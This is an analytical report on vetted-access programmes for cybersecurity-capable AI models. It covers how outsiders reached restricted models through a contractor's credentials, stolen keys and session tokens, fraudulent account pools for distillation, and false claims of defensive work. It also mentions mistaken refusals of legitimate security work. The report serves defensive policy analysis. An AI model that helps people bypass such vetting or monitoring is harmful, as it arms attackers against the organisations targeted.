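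A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked dual-use security work. The safeguards therefore did not have to separate defenders from attackers, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the survey behind the data covered a limited number of partners.

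These figures count the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough. The same day, it announced a separate programme to send models and engineers to organisations defending power grids, water systems and transport networks. This resembles the extra support that the differential-access researchers wanted for critical organisations with few security staff.

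### The expanded Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that gave vetted security teams lighter safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 it merged the two into a programme with three tiers. All three tiers include Mythos, so the tier determines which safeguards apply, not which model the user gets.

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that flaws are real. Individuals can apply, as can organisations of any size.
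- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. It is for testing firms and companies' own testing teams, with up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for teams authorised to attack critical systems, such as power grids or the networks that banks use to transfer money, in order to test them. Each organisation can have up to 25 users.

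Existing Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models. A small number of organisations can still give many people access. If each of the roughly 200 organisations admitted by June filled 25 places, about 5,000 people would have Anthropic's lightest safeguards, though the real number may be far smaller.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work.

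For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does red teaming. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, membership of an international body for incident responders, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

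Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. However, applicants only have to declare that they meet the security requirements, which for Red Team Access include background checks and control of the devices their staff use. Anthropic does not describe any routine inspection to confirm these declarations.

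An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing an organisation that has proved its identity, including that its main business is not cyber defence or that its government might be able to force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. Government testing teams can still apply for Red Team Access.

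The rules have kept changing. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By early December it aimed to answer Defense Access applicants within two days and Red Team Access applicants within two weeks, but Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target.

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists who need advanced capabilities. The approvals are separate, so a security team with Specialized Access is still subject to the standard biology safeguards.

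### The December deadline for API keys

Many organisations use AI models through their own software, which identifies itself with an API key, a reusable secret string. Anyone who copies the key can use the model on the organisation's account, however strictly the AI company checked the organisation's identity before granting access.

Defense Access currently requires a second login step and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, users must use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation, which issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). An attacker could still steal one of these credentials but would have less time to use it.

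Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must declare that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps require them to turn off API keys. Customers who joined before October can keep their existing access under the old terms and security requirements.

### How the two programmes compare

Both companies want to monitor approved users, which is difficult if they can't see the requests. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the AI company does not store their requests or the model's answers. Security teams have good reason to want this, since their requests may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet.

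Anthropic normally requires data storage, which lasts 30 days for Mythos, and human review of requests that its automated systems flag. Customers who already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

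| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: adults in supported regions, businesses and governments. Red: organisations | Defense: individuals and organisations on paid plans. Red Team and Specialized: organisations |
| Evidence required | Individuals: an identity check. Organisations: may have to describe their capabilities and intended work and provide verification details | Defense: photo ID or business details, plus a description of the work. Red Team: proof of testing experience. Specialized: proof of authority to test critical systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
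| What is unlocked | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on newer models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet in every tier, with lighter cybersecurity safeguards in the higher tiers |
| Login rules | Individuals: a physical security key. Red organisations: single sign-on and a second login step, according to TrustList. GPT-6 Cyber: API requests only from approved internet addresses | Defense: a second login step and seven-day API keys until 15 December, then phishing-resistant login and no API keys. Red Team: phishing-resistant login, company accounts and controlled devices. Specialized: also single sign-on and malware protection |
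| Monitoring and data retention | Automated monitoring. Approval does not change storage settings or grant zero data retention. Customers with zero data retention need an extra safety system for GPT-6 Cyber | Storage and human review of flagged requests by default. Customers with an existing exemption can keep it for internal use |
| Use for customers | Not allowed. OpenAI has a separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service. Customers may receive reviewed results or use a restricted defensive product, but may not give the model instructions |
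| Withdrawal | Individuals can lose access if their plan or account security no longer qualifies, and must reapply | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal |

Anthropic publishes much more than OpenAI about the evidence it accepts from organisations, which helps both honest applicants and impostors prepare. OpenAI's published login rule for individuals is stricter, because Anthropic will not require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access until 15 December. The table compares the companies' requirements but does not cover how carefully they check applicants' answers.

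Without rules on customers, an approved company could pass its access on to people nobody has checked. Anthropic lets a security firm's own staff use the model and give the client a finished report. In October it was not yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves. By December it accepted such applications for defensive products, as long as the customer couldn't direct the model or see its raw answers.

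### The US government's part

For part of June 2026, the US government influenced who could use new models at all. President Trump signed an order that month for a voluntary framework that would let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported on 26 June that the government was intervening before the framework was fully worked out.

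Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them, to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval, and the government lifted the restrictions.

OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. It didn't name them, and the report gives no criteria for choosing them. The company called the limit temporary and said such a process should not "become the long-term default". People without Daybreak approval can now use Sol with standard safeguards.

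The government has kept a permanent role in Anthropic's highest tier, where it helps review every applicant. It may know things about an organisation that a private company cannot find out. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published how they divide the decision or what happens if they disagree.

### Objections from security researchers

Some complaints come from people whose legitimate work the safeguards blocked. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a first-hand account by someone who tests companies' defences and ran into Anthropic's new safeguards that April while using Claude Code for research. The tester argued that AI greatly speeds up this kind of testing and noted that only organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic" could use Mythos.

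Verification can fix this for people who qualify. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that when it got approval under the original programme, "the path was open in 3 hours". The wait for Red Team Access is now more than two weeks in some cases. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is long for a company that applies during a break-in. Approved users also still encounter some mistaken refusals.

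Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down may lose business to one they accept, even if the rejected firm has better staff. Published criteria reduce this risk, but both companies keep the final decision, and neither describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

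The sharpest criticism in June was of the government's action against Fable, not of tiers for vetted users. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found only risks that were also present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones.

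His argument would also apply to access tiers if attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. Refusing a defender would then do little to stop attacks and would leave that defender worse equipped. Anthropic claimed only that Glasswing would give defenders a head start, not that it could permanently keep such capabilities from criminals. OpenAI likewise expected in February that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including some that anyone could download.

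## How have outsiders reached AI models they were not entitled to use?

Project Glasswing could give defenders a head start only if Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview away from everyone else. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few outsiders were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Most of the other public cases involve ordinary accounts, which anyone in a supported country can open and have the standard safeguards. A person who steals or fakes one gets free or prohibited use of a model. Abuse of a verified account could be much more dangerous because it also provides the lighter safeguards meant for defenders.

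### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Bloomberg's report followed two weeks later and cited documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group met in a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group had been using Mythos regularly since the first day, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

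Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm who the users were, how they got in or how long they had been there.

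According to Bloomberg's source, as relayed by other outlets, one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. By this account, they guessed where to find Mythos using their knowledge of Anthropic's past habits and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to Mythos, but it doesn't show how they got it or what else they could access.

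The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks and gave the model harmless tasks. Its members described themselves as curious, though SiliconANGLE reports that they also wanted to avoid detection. Keeping to harmless tasks could have helped with that, because a monitoring system that looks for harmful requests is unlikely to flag them. To detect the group, Anthropic or its vendor would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the contractor's login.

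Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), took the incident as a sign that Anthropic was not detecting the access. He is probably right, since the group could still demonstrate the model after two weeks and Anthropic's statement referred to "a report". Anthropic may have noticed something earlier without saying so, but as far as outsiders can tell, the incident came to light because someone spoke to a journalist.

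It is also unclear when the access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access, which means it lasted at least about two weeks. Anthropic does not appear to have published an end date or the findings of its inquiry. It went ahead with expanding Glasswing on 2 June, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

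David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. With that many users, a leak can be likely even if each person poses little risk. If 2,000 people could use the model, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lending or losing their access within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%.

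However, the reported leak came through a contractor who had access in order to test models, not through a participating company. So stricter admission checks for Glasswing would have made no difference. To prevent the leak, Anthropic would have had to apply equally strict rules to the suppliers who worked on the model. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China must already have done so, but he offered no evidence.

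### Stolen keys and logins

Criminals also run models on other people's accounts, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that LLMjacking could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Some attackers wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom an AI company had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries.

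By 2026, victims were receiving bills for outsiders' use of AI models. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, is by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, which had handled cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges at individual organisations exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some totals reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

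Attackers found some of the credentials in public code on GitHub, where developers had left them by mistake. They also stole passwords and took over logged-in sessions. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never activated the AI services. The attackers had broken into their cloud accounts and switched the services on. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar case, investigated by Fortinet's researchers, in which someone used a leaked administrator's key for Amazon's cloud to subscribe to AI models. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still lose money this way, and it may have nobody watching for AI charges.

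Many attackers resell the access they steal. Google's researchers describe gateways called "LLM Mixers", which combine many stolen keys into one service. One service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. It left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs, equal to the price of more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

The trade has also become more specialised, with some criminals breaking in and others selling the access. Researchers at Pillar Security found a similar split in a campaign they called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Their decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Attacks on decoys show how hard criminals were looking for exposed AI systems, but not how many real ones they found.

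After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. An attacker who uses malware to copy the token may get into the account without a password, an API key or any login check. A physical security key doesn't prevent this, because the user has already used it to log in.

The identity company Okta measured what one collection of stolen data contained. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes the study, which examined 7 gigabytes of data that someone had released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included:

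- 555 readable login tokens that were probably for AI services.
- 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. An attacker can use such a token without decrypting it.
- 24 API keys for AI-related services that still worked, or about one for every 245 computers.

In the whole collection, 1,843 tokens had not expired on the day of the release. The article doesn't make clear whether all of these were for AI services. An unexpired token may also fail, because some organisations accept connections only from approved internet addresses, and a new feature in Google's Chrome browser can tie a token to one device. Still, this was one release on one channel, so the total number of usable tokens in circulation must be much larger.

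Neither Muncaster nor Sugue reports how quickly the victims in Google's study noticed the theft. Charges of $100,000 a day would reach $1 million in ten days, but they can rise much faster or more slowly. In one case, attackers sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second. A spending limit or an alert on unusual volume should catch such a burst, and Google's researchers recommend both.

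These alarms would be far less useful against someone who wanted to use a model for hacking rather than resell access to it. Such an attacker might need only a few hundred requests to find and exploit a flaw, and a company that uses AI heavily would hardly notice the cost. Published cases probably overrepresent thieves who run up large bills, because victims are more likely to notice them.

### Fraudulent accounts and their resale

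Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. Their purpose was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

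Developers in this position can buy access from commercial proxy services instead of opening thousands of accounts themselves. These services run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of its other customers. Like Fox Tempest, the proxy services handle the account checks for their customers.

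Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the total as more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators concentrated on software engineering and on tasks the model carries out independently. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

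Those exchanges average about 26 a day per account over 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many, and the individual requests were fairly harmless, so an employee who reviewed the accounts one at a time might find nothing wrong with most of them. In the February cases, Anthropic noticed that hundreds of accounts were sending very similar requests about the same narrow skills. Some of DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronized activity.

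Anthropic has not said how soon it detected most of these campaigns. It caught MiniMax's while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect almost half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The Alibaba campaign lasted about six weeks, and the letter followed five days after it ended. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic stopped the operators or they already had what they wanted.

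In February Anthropic had announced new tools to detect coordinated accounts, along with stricter verification for some kinds of customer. The Alibaba campaign began two months later, used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined, and produced nearly twice as many exchanges. The new measures may have helped Anthropic recognise the campaign sooner or made accounts more expensive to obtain, but they didn't prevent fraud on this scale.

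All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants the US government to act against them. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are probably more reliable than the claims about who was responsible, because Anthropic can count the accounts in its own records but has to infer who controls them. For the February cases, it described some of its evidence, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same operators on their own platforms.

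The letter warned that distillation would help China catch up with Mythos Preview. This does not imply that the operators had used Mythos. They wanted a very large number of ordinary answers, so they had no obvious need for lighter safeguards.

### Claiming to be a defender

Some attackers have told the model that they are defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to help break into organisations' systems. The group posed as a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

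The group made this claim in its requests, and the model had no way to check it. Unlike the criminals who deceived certificate authorities, the group did not have to forge a document or register a company.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. This response was quicker than those to the thefts of signing keys at Bit9 and elsewhere. But the group had started its attacks before the investigation began, and the bans could not undo the break-ins that had already succeeded.

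An identity check would have given Anthropic something to compare with the group's story. It might not have been enough, since a state can set up a real security company with real employees, but passing it would have taken more preparation than making a false statement in a request.

### Ordinary accounts and verified tiers

The table separates the cases by the kind of access involved.

| Case | Kind of access | How it came to light | How soon it stopped |
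|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted model, reportedly through a contractor's login | Someone told Bloomberg | After at least two weeks; end date not public |
| Stolen keys and logins in Google's 2026 report | Customers' cloud and AI accounts; no verified tier reported | Not reported for individual victims | In some cases, only after $1 million in charges |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Anthropic saw coordinated patterns | Not public; Anthropic detected MiniMax during its campaign |
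| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Anthropic reported it; method of detection unclear | Ended after about six weeks, for unclear reasons |
| State-linked group, reported November 2025 | Ordinary accounts with a false claim of defensive work | Anthropic noticed suspicious activity | Bans during an investigation of about ten days |

The Mythos incident comes closest to abuse of a verified tier, because Anthropic had reserved the model for organisations it chose. But according to public accounts, the group did not deceive Anthropic into approving it or take over an approved organisation's account.

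Anthropic's February statement also hints that fraudsters had targeted programmes with special admission rules. The company said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". Some applicants had therefore probably posed as security researchers, though Anthropic did not say how many, or whether the research accounts came with lighter safeguards. These fraudsters wanted large volumes of answers, so free credit or higher usage limits may have attracted them more than lighter safeguards.

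None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone getting into OpenAI's Daybreak or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program under false pretences and using the lighter safeguards for an attack. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the checks work, because the oldest of these programmes began only in early 2026 and an AI company that discovered such a case might prefer not to publicise it.

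Abuse of a verified account would also be harder to notice than most of the abuse above. When an impostor pays for their own account, no victim receives an unexpected bill. The impostor doesn't need thousands of accounts, and can openly ask for help with work that would look suspicious from an ordinary user. Theft of a verified user's credentials could be just as hard to see in the published figures, which show how much stolen access cost the victims but not which safeguards applied to it.

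## What does this history predict for verified-user access to AI?

Nobody has yet publicly confirmed an attack through a verified-user programme, so predictions rest mostly on how older systems of trust failed. Those systems failed in four ways, and each is a reason to expect a similar failure with verified AI accounts. Old exclusions in antivirus products suggest a fifth problem. Evidence could still prove any of these expectations wrong, and the AI companies probably already hold much of it.

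### Thieves will steal verified accounts

The attackers who breached Bit9 wanted its signing key because other companies' computers trusted software signed with it. Similarly, a verified AI account is attractive to attackers because its owner has already passed the checks.

Theft of ordinary AI accounts is an established business. According to SecurityBrief US, Google reported in September 2026 that demand for stolen logins to Gemini, Claude and some coding tools had risen sharply, and that average prices had more than doubled during the year. Some password-stealing malware now also searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain readable API keys. But many buyers seem to want mainly cheap access. Techzine reports that resellers in one large campaign charged 40 to 60% less than the retail price. Rising prices are therefore weak evidence of demand for verified accounts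 specifically.

Physical security keys should make login theft rarer, as hardware storage seems to have done for the theft of signing keys, but they don't protect a session after the user has logged in. Requiring them only for members would also leave out suppliers' employees, and outsiders reportedly used one such employee's login to reach Mythos Preview.

An AI company could test this prediction by publishing how many verified accounts are stolen each year. If a programme with thousands of members had almost no thefts, and the company had a good way of detecting them, that would count against the prediction. Criminals advertising access to a named tier at a premium would support it, but someone would have to buy and test that access, as Microsoft's source did with Fox Tempest, because sellers sometimes lie about what they have.

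### Fraudsters will pass the checks and sell the access

Vendors of code-signing certificates deceived certificate authorities so that their customers didn't have to. Proxy services already do much the same with ordinary Claude accounts, and Anthropic has named its security research programmes among the routes that fraudsters used most. The conditions for a trade in verified accounts exist, although nobody has publicly documented one.

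Reselling AI access is riskier for the seller than reselling signatures. A criminal who buys a signature can use the signed file anywhere, but someone who buys access to a fraudulent AI account has to keep sending requests through it. The AI company can look for signs in those requests that several unrelated people are sharing the account. A business that resells AI access might therefore be smaller or shorter-lived than Fox Tempest's.

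Approving a fraudulent organisation can do more damage than approving a fraudulent individual. In the developer console, Anthropic suspends an organisation's access if it exceeds the user limit for either of the two higher tiers. Defense Access has no default user limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, while in August 2026 OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals. Retries help honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but they also help fraudsters learn what works. Certificate authorities struggled to keep out returning applicants.

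The best test of the vetting would be a random audit of approved accounts, because a company can learn little about the fraud it missed from the accounts it caught. If 0.5% of accounts were fraudulent, an audit of 600 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fraudulent account. Auditors would have to check more than the original application documents, since a good forgery would pass again. Finding no fraud in a much larger sample would be good evidence that the vetting works.

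### Attackers will misuse genuine members' access

Attackers abused vulnerable drivers and Windows' own tools, which passed every identity check because they were genuine. A security tester with verified access to an AI model could likewise use it to attack a company that never agreed to a test, or an intruder could do so from the tester's computer. In 2025, the malicious Nx packages similarly used the AI assistants on developers' computers.

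In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, but an attacker has no reason to state one. Much of the work that Red Team Access allows is legitimate only if the target's owner has agreed to it. The model usually can't confirm that, so Anthropic has to rely largely on the customer's word.

This is probably the hardest kind of misuse to detect, because the account, the person and the type of work can all be genuine. Investigators would most likely confirm it by tracing a break-in from the victim back to a verified member's account.

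The AI companies could also publish the results of their investigations into members. Anthropic has done this for accounts in general, with an analysis of 832 that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That period ended before Project Glasswing began, so the analysis can't show how often members of the newer programmes misuse their access. A similar analysis of verified accounts would be much more useful if it also gave the number that the company investigated and cleared.

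### Claims that nobody checks will be worthless

Anyone can tell a model that they are a defender, just as fake crawlers could copy Googlebot's name exactly. A group linked to the Chinese state posed as a security firm when using Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that other attackers had posed as students or researchers to get help from Gemini.

If 990 defenders and 10 criminals ask for help and all of them claim to be defenders, 1% of the people making the claim are criminals, the same share as in the whole group. The claim would help tell the two apart only if criminals made it less often than defenders. An AI company could check this by comparing how often banned and honest users make such claims. It could also send a model the same sensitive requests with and without the claim. If the model helped more often with the claim, attackers would have a good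 reason to make it.

Making models ignore these claims would not end the problem, because attackers may turn to stealing or fraudulently obtaining verified accounts instead. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shift in five malicious programs, which first carried forged signatures and then used more sophisticated methods after antivirus products had detected them. Better safeguards elsewhere could therefore lead more attackers to try to get through the vetting.

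### Exceptions will outlast their reasons

Some antivirus exclusions for Exchange probably stayed in place after Microsoft advised against them, and Windows accepted drivers with old signatures for years. Verified-user programmes are less than a year old, but they already have several exceptions for earlier members and older products.

Anthropic lets members who joined before October 2026 keep the old terms on their existing models, and gives no end date for this. Its exemptions from data retention last until a replacement system is ready, but it gives no date for that either.

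OpenAI has set an end date for one of its exceptions. Customers who already have approval can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model, until OpenAI removes it from the API on 1 February 2027. OpenAI also changed a risky default. With earlier models, an approved customer's API request could get the lightest safeguards available to that customer unless the request specified otherwise. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, the same request gets the standard safeguards, although earlier models can keep the old default in some older versions of OpenAI's software.

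Deadlines can also slip. In August OpenAI told individual members to register a physical security key by 1 September, but in later instructions it gave them until 1 October. Microsoft delayed its driver rule for much longer, by more than a year.

None of this shows that any exception has yet lasted longer than it was needed. Customers need time to change their systems, and an abrupt cut-off could interrupt defensive work. The prediction will look stronger if Anthropic's old terms still apply at the end of 2027, and weaker if Anthropic enforces its 15 December deadline for Defense Access, OpenAI removes the old model in February, and both companies withdraw access from members who no longer need it.

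### Where the comparison with code signing breaks down

Verified accounts should be much easier to withdraw than code-signing certificates. A signed file can work offline for years, and revoking its certificate sometimes fails to stop it. A hosted model runs on the AI company's computers or a cloud provider's, so the user has to send a new request for every answer. The company can log or refuse each request, or close the account everywhere at once, without waiting for customers to install an updated blocklist.

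The advantage doesn't extend to answers the model has already given. If the model has found a flaw for an attacker or written an attack tool, the attacker still has it after the account is closed. The attacker can use the flaw until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Similarly, malware that a criminal signed and timestamped before the certificate's revocation date can still pass signature checks.

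The company can also review only the requests it keeps. Filters can block a harmful request as it arrives, but an investigator can't look for a pattern a month later if nobody stored the requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of flagged requests, which Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that have an exemption from data retention, so it may be unable to examine those members' past requests.

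Outsiders are also much less able to help detect misuse of verified AI accounts. Anyone who finds signed malware can read the name on the certificate and report it to the CA. Outsiders discovered the misuse of Bit9's key and 11 of the stolen DigiCert certificates this way. An attack tool written by a model normally carries no record of the account that requested it. An AI company that relies on its own monitoring could therefore miss misuse that others in the security industry would have noticed if a certificate had been involved.

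### How much would faster detection help?

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 verified accounts and attackers misuse 0.5% of them, or 50. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days. If the company also took 66 days to notice each misused account, the misuse would total 3,300 account-days. If it took one day, the total would be 50 account-days.

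| Misused accounts | Days until noticed | Account-days of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 3,300 |
| 25 | 66 | 1,650 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Ten thousand accounts is a plausible size for a programme like OpenAI's.
- The 0.5% is invented, because no company has published a rate.
- The 66 days come from malware, not AI accounts, and measure the time to detection rather than revocation.
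- Attackers use each account every day until the company notices, and it then closes the account immediately.
- They don't replace the accounts they lose.
- Every day of misuse does the same amount of harm.

Under these assumptions, halving the number of misused accounts through better vetting halves the misuse, while noticing misuse in one day instead of 66 reduces it by about 98%. To match that through vetting alone, the company would have to let through fewer than one misused account in 10,000, and no certificate authority seems to have come close to that rate.

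After detection, CAs took even longer to revoke the certificates, an average of 171 days. Adding this to the first 66 days gives 237 days, or 11,850 account-days for 50 accounts, although the two averages come from different samples. A company that hosts its own model can avoid nearly all of the 171 days by closing the account itself. It may also be able to shorten the first 66 days, depending on how good its monitoring is.

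The weakest assumption is that every day of misuse does equal harm. An attacker might ask the most valuable questions first. If half of the harm happened on the first day and the rest was spread evenly over the other 65, detection after one day would prevent the other half. If the attacker needed a single flaw and found it in an hour, detection after a day would prevent almost nothing.

Attackers may also replace the accounts they lose. If they replaced them on the same day, fast detection would not reduce the account-days. But over 66 days, they would need 3,300 accounts instead of 50, and strict vetting would make each one harder to get. Fast detection and strict vetting therefore work better together than the table suggests.

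Fast detection also produces false alarms, because honest security testers make requests that look like an attacker's. If the monitoring wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9,950 honest accounts each day, the company would get about ten false alarms a day, or nearly 660 over 66 days, compared with 50 real cases. If it automatically closed every flagged account, it would lock out far more honest users than attackers.

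### How well do the current rules match the safeguards that worked?

No one has measured how any of the safeguards for signed software affects the total number of attacks, so their record is only a rough guide. Both companies have adopted versions of several of these safeguards.

| Safeguard for software | What the AI companies do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep keys in hardware | OpenAI requires a physical security key from individuals. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login for its higher tiers, and from 15 December for Defense Access | Anthropic's earlier members can stay on old terms for existing models |
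| Shorten the life of credentials | Anthropic limits Defense Access API keys to seven days and will then ban them | Neither company's published rules give an expiry date for the approval itself |
| Revoke quickly | Both can withdraw access without relying on a CA | Neither promises to act within a stated time, as CAs must, and neither can recall past answers |
| Inspect files despite a valid signature | Safeguards and monitoring continue after approval | Zero data retention limits later investigation |
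| Allow only what each user needs | OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. Anthropic separates three tiers and limits users in the top two | Defense Access has no default user limit and covers everyone on a Team plan |
| Share information about abusers | Neither company describes such a scheme in its programme rules | A fraudster whom one company rejects could apply to the other |

Adding an expiry date to approvals would be a fairly easy improvement. A member who changes jobs or stops doing security work has little reason to tell the AI company, and an annual renewal would catch some of these cases. It would do less against a fraudster with a convincing identity, who could renew.

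The lack of information sharing is harder to fix, because AI companies could face the same competition concerns as certificate authorities. A mistaken entry on a shared list could also shut an honest researcher out of every major model.

### What does vetting cost defenders?

In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. It was trying to reduce both problems.

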